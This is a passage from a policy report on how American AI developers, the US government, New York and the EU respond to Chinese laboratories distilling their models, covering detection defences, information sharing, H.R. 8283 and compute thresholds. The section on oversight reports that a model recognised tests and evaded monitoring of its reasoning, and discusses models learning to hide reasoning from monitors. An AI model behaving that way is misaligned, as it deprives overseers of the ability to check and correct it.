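OpenAI has handled a similar problem in cybersecurity more openly. On its *Cyber Safety* page, it tells developers that it may reroute risky-looking requests to an older model, GPT-5.2, and that automated detection can mistake legitimate work for misuse. People whose work keeps triggering the filters can use a trusted-access programme. Doing the same for distillation would alert some copiers, but customers with genuine projects would know why the answers had changed and what to do about it.

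### Sharing information between competitors

A copier can spread its requests over several sellers so that none sees the whole campaign. Suppose each of four companies investigates when it finds 10,000 requests of the same unusual type. A copier that sends 8,000 to each company triggers no investigation, although the four receive 32,000 in total. The advisory therefore recommends comparing activity across model developers, cloud providers and the services that pass requests between them. Useful information includes internet addresses, domains, query volumes and timing.

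Anthropic shares technical indicators with other laboratories, cloud providers and authorities. OpenAI shared its findings on the July campaign with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and through government channels. It also worked with outside providers to stop accounts using their services.

These companies are competitors, so antitrust law limits what they may agree to. In a 2014 policy statement, the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. A list of internet addresses used with stolen access keys fits that description well. A list of paying customers suspected of training on the answers fits it less clearly, since training on purchased answers probably isn't hacking.

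How the companies use the information may matter more than the information itself. If each decides independently whether to ban an account, the arrangement looks like ordinary fraud prevention, but a court might see an agreement to refuse the same customers as a group boycott, especially since the companies' terms forbid customers from building competing products. A small American developer on a shared list could lose access to every leading model.

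Sharing also spreads mistakes. A customer wrongly banned by one company can usually turn to another, but not if the second company acts on the first one's suspicion. Companies could reduce both problems by sharing technical evidence without their verdict on the customer, leaving out prices and business plans, and letting customers challenge an entry. These steps would make sharing slower, and copiers such as MiniMax allegedly adapt within a day.

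### What the defences cannot reach

Defences that depend on spotting a copier's requests fail when the copier instead buys logs of other people's conversations, as Tom's Hardware points out. Those people may have been legitimate customers asking ordinary questions, so the developer would have had no reason to ban them or alter their answers. Hiding the model's reasoning still limits what the logs contain, and a watermark might survive in them, but neither prevents the logs from being sold.

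A more basic difficulty is that the useful answers customers pay for are also good training data. Javaheri and colleagues give the example of a researcher who asks for a proof. A copier who wants to improve a model's mathematics might ask for the same proof, and leaving out steps would hurt both. They expect a seller that did this to lose customers to sellers that did not.

They see more promise in defences that examine many related requests together, but think existing ones mostly detect a campaign after it has happened. Real-time detection is hard when the requests come from many accounts in different places. Blocking a whole subject can work, as Zhipu's abandoned attempt on Claude Fable 5 suggests, but such filters also block people trying to fix security flaws.

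Just Security concludes that private defences haven't changed the underlying incentives and will not deter Chinese laboratories. The low price of answers supports this: if defences tripled the estimated $12 million cost of the exchanges that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba, it would still be modest for a company of Alibaba's size. However, a source told Reuters that better safeguards had partly delayed Z.AI's GLM-5.5, so defences may slow a company they do not deter. An attacker that has to find new accounts, clean its data and test for altered answers loses time as well as money.

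### How the defences obstruct oversight

Some defences, most clearly hiding a model's reasoning, also make it harder to know whether the model is safe. A reasoning trace can show that a model has noticed a test or is planning something its answer doesn't mention. Outsiders who see only a summary may miss this, which is why the *SayDo* comparison of Chinese and American models was hard to interpret.

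Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* discusses OpenAI's safety report for the models, which says that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra and was better at evading the monitoring of its reasoning in some tests. In the same release, OpenAI strengthened the protections that keep outsiders from reading that reasoning, so people who want to check OpenAI's account of the problem must now rely more heavily on OpenAI.

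Hiding the reasoning can also help the developer's own oversight. If customers could read every step, the developer would have a reason to train the model to reason in a presentable way, and the model might then learn to leave out what a monitor most needs to see. OpenAI made a similar argument when it released o1. This is a good reason to keep the raw reasoning from the public, but not from an independent evaluator bound by a confidentiality agreement.

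Safety researchers also behave a lot like copiers. To test a model, they send thousands of similar prompts through an automated system, often overnight and from a new account, and they may ask it to explain its reasoning. Saebo and colleagues, for example, sent over 1,000 requests to each model. A detector could easily mistake this work for distillation, and a study of how a model's behaviour passes to a student model would actually involve distillation.

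A ban would stop such a study, but secretly altered answers could be worse, because the researchers would publish results about a model that ordinary customers never use. Those results might make the model look weaker or less safe than it is, or miss a danger that appears only in its normal answers. The agencies evidently saw this risk, since they advise companies to tell AI safety researchers and outside evaluators when they change a model.

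A company can do that only for researchers it knows about. Government institutes and established laboratories could register their accounts, but a graduate student with a personal subscription would probably not think to, or might not qualify. Anthropic's stricter checks cover educational accounts and security research programmes, which independent researchers would naturally use. Registration also gives the company a say in who may test it and advance notice of the tests. An independent body could run the register instead, so that researchers' access didn't depend on the company they were testing.

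## Can governments extend oversight duties or penalties to distilled models?

A developer can sue a company that copies its model or ban the company's accounts, but it cannot make the company test the resulting model. A government could punish the copying itself, or it could regulate that model regardless of how the company trained it. In 2026, American federal policy has mostly aimed to punish copying. The laws that might apply to the model itself come from New York, California and the European Union.

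### The White House memo and the threat of sanctions

On 23 April 2026, Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused foreign entities of industrial-scale distillation in a memo known as NSTM-4. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026), the memo commits the administration to tell American AI companies who is copying their models and how, help the companies coordinate, work with them on best practices, and "explore a range of measures" to hold foreign actors accountable.

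Only the last commitment concerns punishment, and it contains no specific penalty. IAPS objects that the memo doesn't explain how the government would enforce it and doesn't deal with copiers' access to American chips. Although Kratsios warned that copying strips out guardrails, none of the four commitments involves testing the copied models or requiring their developers to make them safer. The day after the memo, the State Department reportedly told its diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and sent Beijing a formal message.

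Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was more specific on 23 July, shortly after Kratsios accused Moonshot of copying Claude Fable 5. According to the Reuters review of Chinese documents, he wrote on X that sanctions and Entity List designations "will be on the table" when covert, industrial-scale distillation amounts to theft of intellectual property. The Entity List is the US Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations to which exports need a licence.

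In mid-November Hansen was still urging the government to list the Chinese laboratories. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Commerce listed seven companies on 23 November, but these were Southeast Asian firms. The best known, Megaspeed, faced allegations that it had helped supply restricted chips to China.

Putting a company on the Entity List may do little to stop it from copying models. The Commerce Department listed Zhipu, one of the accused companies, in January 2025 for allegedly helping China's military to modernise, but Anthropic still counted over 3.4 million exchanges from Zhipu in June and July 2026. The listing restricts what Americans may export to Zhipu, chiefly chips, while Zhipu allegedly got Claude's answers through access that Anthropic's rules already prohibited. A company with fewer chips may even have more reason to distil,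 since distillation saves computing. Broader sanctions that froze American assets would be a stronger deterrent for companies that have them.

### What H.R. 8283 would punish

The most detailed plan for penalties is H.R. 8283, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026). Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced it on 15 April. It would create a category called a "model extraction attack", which means extracting a closed-source model's capabilities without authorisation to "replicate, develop, train, or improve another AI model". The querying must also meet at least one of these conditions:

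- it gets round access controls, identity checks or geographic limits;
- it uses fraudulent or unauthorised credentials;
- it breaks terms of service that specifically forbid using the outputs to develop or train another model.

Officials could infer the purpose of the queries from their volume, timing, coordination between accounts and focus on particular skills. Anthropic has published this kind of evidence about the Chinese laboratories. The bill would therefore let the government act without seeing a rival's training data.

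The definitions leave out several cases from the dispute. A closed-source model is one whose owner keeps the weights private, so distilling OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b, which the security agencies included in their September list against Moonshot, would not be covered. The penalties apply only to foreign entities, so they would not apply to xAI's training on OpenAI's outputs. Distillation that follows the seller's terms is also exempt.

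The bill also covers foreign resellers that knowingly provide accounts to get around a seller's location limits. It exempts services that only help people in restricted countries reach the internet for free expression.

Within 180 days of enactment, the government would have to assess which foreign entities had extracted American models or supplied the accounts. It would report to Congress 30 days later, then every year for three years, and publish an "AI Model Extraction Attackers List". The original text gave the State Department most of this work, but IAPS says a committee amendment moved it to the Commerce Department.

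The agencies that manage the Entity List would then vote on adding the companies they had identified, along with affiliates at least half owned by those companies. As introduced, the bill requires a vote only on extraction identified after the first assessment. If it became law on 1 January 2027, that assessment would be due by 30 June, so a company that had stopped copying by then might avoid the vote. The power to block property also covers companies identified in the first assessment, but the bill says only that the president "may" use it.

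Just Security defends this discretion because it lets the president offer to hold back sanctions if a laboratory stops copying. But it also lets a president give up the sanctions in return for something unrelated, such as a trade concession.

FDD Action, an advocacy group that endorses the bill, argues in *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) that the penalties would make copying cost more than it yields. The Congressional Budget Office's cost estimate, *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), however, projects that the bill would affect very few additional people and entities and cost $35 million through 2031, including the equivalent of five full-time staff. Even a few designations could deter others if the penalties were severe enough.

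### Objections from the bill's supporters

Much of the criticism comes from people who want a law of this kind. Maldonado (2026), in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, calls the bill a strong starting point but wants it changed so that it does not discourage legitimate research. SunMedia's Taiwanese report *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (2026) explains the main worry, that private contracts would determine who faces federal sanctions. A seller could change what the government may punish by changing its terms overnight. The proposed remedy is to require both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction for sanctions.

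That remedy would protect a foreign university group that openly used its own account and broke a clause on training. It would still cover the campaigns Anthropic describes, in which copiers allegedly used thousands of fraudulent accounts.

Critics also want the government to publish a summary of the evidence against each company on the attackers list, since the list might otherwise rest on what AI companies choose to disclose. The problems with dates in the agencies' September advisory make this demand reasonable. As introduced, the bill forbids the government to publish a seller's confidential information without permission, so the seller could block publication of the most useful evidence.

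Penalties would also impose costs on American companies. Just Security notes that cloud providers would have to screen their customers for listed laboratories and their affiliates, and that full sanctions could affect payments, hosting and licensing. It is unclear how penalties would affect American firms that have built products on Chinese open-weight models. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, has acknowledged building such a product, according to The New Indian Express' *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models*. CBO expects the total cost to private companies to fall well below $214 million a year, the level at which federal law treats such a mandate as expensive.

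### Has the House passed it?

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved H.R. 8283 by 43 votes to 0 on 22 April. Huxiu reported on 10 July that the House had passed the bill, but its source probably confused the committee's vote with a vote of the whole House. On 29 July SunMedia reported only the committee's approval, and in November Hansen was still asking the federal government to pass the bill.

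Just Security reported in the spring that the bill could also become law as part of the annual defence bill. The House passed its version of the defence bill by 219 votes to 206 on 22 July, according to MeriTalk. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, reported that leaders of both chambers agreed in early December to attach three bills on chips to the final version. H.R. 8283 was not among them. The final text had not come out, so it could still include a provision on distillation.

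As of early December 2026, one committee has approved H.R. 8283. If Congress does not enact the bill by 3 January 2027, it lapses and a member would have to reintroduce it. Democrats will control both chambers by then, but the committee's unanimous vote suggests that a new version could win support from both parties.

### Bills on information sharing and standards

Two other 2026 bills would help sellers defend themselves. The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act would exempt AI companies from antitrust liability when they share information in good faith about AI security risks, including distillation campaigns. The attorney general could ask a court to stop companies from abusing the exemption, according to *Reps. Whitesides and Latta, Sens. Schiff and Banks Introduce Bipartisan Bill*, from the office of Rep. George Whitesides.

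The same bill would let companies agree to delay or limit the release of high-risk models without fear of an antitrust suit, provided they gave written notice first. This could matter more for oversight than the provisions on distillation. Anthropic has been reluctant to slow down alone, but the exemption would let the leading American companies agree to take an extra month for testing. Chinese laboratories would have no duty to join them and could use the month to catch up.

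The AI Cyber Defense Act, from October, would give the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) 180 days to define distillation attacks and develop voluntary standards for detecting and preventing them (The Korea Times, *US bill names N. Korea, Iran among countries of concern*). One of its sponsors said it was "incredibly expensive" for American companies to stay ahead and that distillation rewards theft over innovation (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). But the standards would be for sellers, who already pay for oversight and would pay for these defences too.

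The Commerce Department's November 2026 rule on remote access to chips is separate from these bills. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that gives Chinese-owned companies more than a set amount of computing power, according to The National Law Review (2026).

### China's position

China's government encourages distillation and denies that its companies have done anything wrong. A US official told Reuters that at the Chengdu talks in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as standard practice but were open to acting against intellectual property theft.

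Bessent set the same condition for sanctions that month, but American law may not treat distillation as theft, since neither copyright nor trade secret law fits a model's answers well. IAPS wants Congress to settle the question for sanctions by declaring that companies identified under H.R. 8283 have engaged in significant theft of trade secrets, though this would not bind Beijing.

China's industrial policy supports distillation because it produces smaller, cheaper models that factories can use. Shanghai and Shenzhen have also encouraged techniques that reduce the need for computing power. The policy does not call for distilling American models, so China could keep it and still forbid the use of false accounts to collect foreign models' outputs. Chinese developers have asked the industry ministry for guidance, which suggests that they see some risk in the current uncertainty.

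Chinese law already imposes some oversight on these companies. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require developers to use training data from lawful sources and to respect intellectual property. Services that can influence public opinion also need a security assessment before launching to the public in China. The rules focus heavily on political content, and a model that passes the assessment could still help a foreign user write an exploit.

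### Do oversight laws count a distilled model?

Under most laws on frontier models, coverage depends on how much computing was used to train the model. Distillation weakens this approach because it lets a developer reach a given ability with less computing of its own.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers general-purpose models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but only when a developer applies them to a model it is building on. A student is a separate model, so the computing used to train its teacher does not count toward the student's total. The law's main duties, such as publishing and following a plan for managing catastrophic risks, apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

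New York's legislators tried to close this gap with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which they passed in June 2025. As passed, the act covered models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations at a computing cost above $100 million, and any model produced by "knowledge distillation" from such a model at a computing cost above $5 million. The $5.576 million that DeepSeek reported for V3's final training run would have just exceeded the $5 million threshold.

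Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and follows California's much more closely, including the $500 million revenue threshold. California's law has no distillation clause, so New York's may not have survived the amendments, and the amended definition needs to be checked.

Even the original clause would have been hard to apply to a foreign copy. It defined knowledge distillation as supervised learning in which a larger model, or its output, helps to train a smaller one with similar capabilities. New York would have had to show that the student had trained on the teacher's outputs, that the teacher was larger and had been trained with over $10^{26}$ operations, and that the two had similar capabilities. Companies seldom publish the size or training compute of their proprietary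 models. A student that learned by reinforcement learning, with the teacher only grading its answers, would probably have fallen outside the definition.

Federal law could change this again. According to Lau and colleagues, Representative Lori Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act, a bill that would override state AI laws only where they are less strict. The reported changes cover incident reports and AI systems that help build their successors, but not distillation.

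### How the European Union counts the teacher's answers

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, and so imposes much stricter duties, if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations. Both the Act's preamble and the European Commission's 2025 guidelines include the computing used to generate synthetic data in that total. If a model is trained on answers from someone else's model, the computing used to generate those answers therefore appears to count.

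A rough calculation shows how much difference this makes. Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token, and generating text takes about two. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens with 37 billion active parameters:

$$6 \times (3.7\times10^{10}) \times (1.48\times10^{13}) \approx 3.3\times10^{24}$$

Now suppose a company trained a model of the same size and also used all 151 million of the exchanges that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba. At 4,000 output tokens each, they would come to about 604 billion tokens. If the teacher used a trillion parameters for each token, writing them would have taken

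$$2 \times 10^{12} \times (6.04\times10^{11}) \approx 1.2\times10^{24}$$

The total is $4.5\times10^{24}$, less than half the EU threshold. The teacher's size is a guess, and reading the prompts would add to the figure, but even a very large distillation campaign need not push a model over the threshold. The count includes the computing used to produce the teacher's answers but not the computing used to train the teacher, which would put the model over.

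The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk because of its abilities or reach, regardless of how much computing power its training used. It can consider evidence such as benchmark results and user numbers. For a distilled model, this is the most promising route in any of the three laws, because the Commission would need to show only what the model can do, without having to show how its developer trained it.

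The EU also has a disclosure rule that could expose distillation. Providers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training data, and the Commission's template for it has a section where they must name the models that generated any synthetic data. A Chinese developer that had distilled Claude would have to name Claude or publish a misleading summary. Open-weight models are not exempt from this duty.

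### One model in New York and the EU

To see how these laws would work together, suppose a Chinese laboratory trains a model with $4.5\times10^{24}$ operations, counting those used to generate the answers it collected from an American model through resellers. It publishes the weights under a free licence and sells access on its own website to customers in New York and Germany. A New York start-up runs the weights on its own servers, and a German software company builds them into a product.

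| Who | Owes under New York's RAISE Act | Owes under the EU's AI Act | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese laboratory | Nothing, unless a distillation clause applies and its revenue exceeds $500 million | A copyright policy and training-data summary; testing and risk controls if the Commission designates the model | New York's attorney general or the Commission, if the laboratory has local assets or sales to lose |
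| New York start-up | Nothing, because it did not train the model | Nothing, unless it sells in the EU | Not applicable |
| German software company | Nothing | Duties that depend on what its product does | EU and German authorities |
| Developer of the American model | Full duties from January 2027 | Full duties for systemic risk | Authorities in both places |

The row for the American developer assumes that its model is above the computing thresholds and that its revenue is high enough. That developer pays for oversight in both Europe and New York, while the laboratory that trained on its model's answers may owe only two documents in Europe and nothing in New York. Training a larger Chinese model could take more than $10^{26}$ operations even without counting distillation, and its developer would then have the same duties in New York as its American rivals if it had enough revenue.

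Even if a law applied to the laboratory, a government would still have to enforce it. New York's penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, which is little compared with the cost of a serious testing programme. The EU can fine a provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order it to withdraw the model. A laboratory with paying customers in Europe would risk losing that income.

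An order to withdraw the model would stop sales on the laboratory's website, but it would not remove copies that people had already downloaded. The EU also exempts open-source models without systemic risk from the requirement to appoint a representative in Europe, so the Commission might have nobody there to contact.

The German company is the easiest to reach. Under the Commission's guidelines, it can even become legally responsible for the model itself if the laboratory clearly excludes the EU from its licence and the company uses the model there anyway. It would then have to provide documents about training it did not carry out. The start-up in New York is just as easy to reach, but the RAISE Act regulates developers and imposes no duties on a company that only runs the model.

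### Paying for copying or paying for oversight

In the earlier example, a leader spends 100 on capability and 20 on oversight, and a follower spends 30 on distillation and nothing on oversight. The table shows what happens if a policy adds 20 to the follower's costs in different ways.

| Policy | Follower's spending on copying | Expected penalty | Follower's oversight | Gap between leader and follower |
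|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| Defences that make answers dearer | 50 | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| A 20% chance of a penalty of 100 | 30 | 20 | 0 | 70 |
| The same oversight duty as the leader | 30 | 0 | 20 | 70 |

All three policies narrow the cost gap equally, but only the oversight duty leads anyone to test the follower's model. NSTM-4, the threat of sanctions, H.R. 8283 and the two bills on sharing and standards would at most make copying more expensive or riskier. Penalties might still improve safety if they stopped a dangerous model from being trained. But a lab that gave up distillation could train on its own data and still skip oversight.

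H.R. 8283 gives the president discretion over sanctions, so American officials could offer to withhold them from a laboratory that stopped copying, published test results and let outsiders check them. The bill doesn't require such a bargain, and it addresses the theft of American capabilities rather than the safety of foreign models.

IAPS wants to bar federal agencies from using models developed by the entities the bill covers, except for research and national security. If the government instead let agencies buy any model that passed a published set of safety tests, a Chinese developer could become eligible to sell to them by paying for the tests and passing. American developers would have to pass the same tests, so this rule would not require proof of distillation.

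For open-weight models, governments could place duties on the companies that host them for customers, since these companies have local offices and assets. A host that had to show adequate testing would prefer a model its developer had already tested, which would give developers a commercial reason to pay for testing. Until they did, hosts such as the New York start-up, which copied nothing, would bear the cost. The rule would not cover people who run the weights on their own machines.
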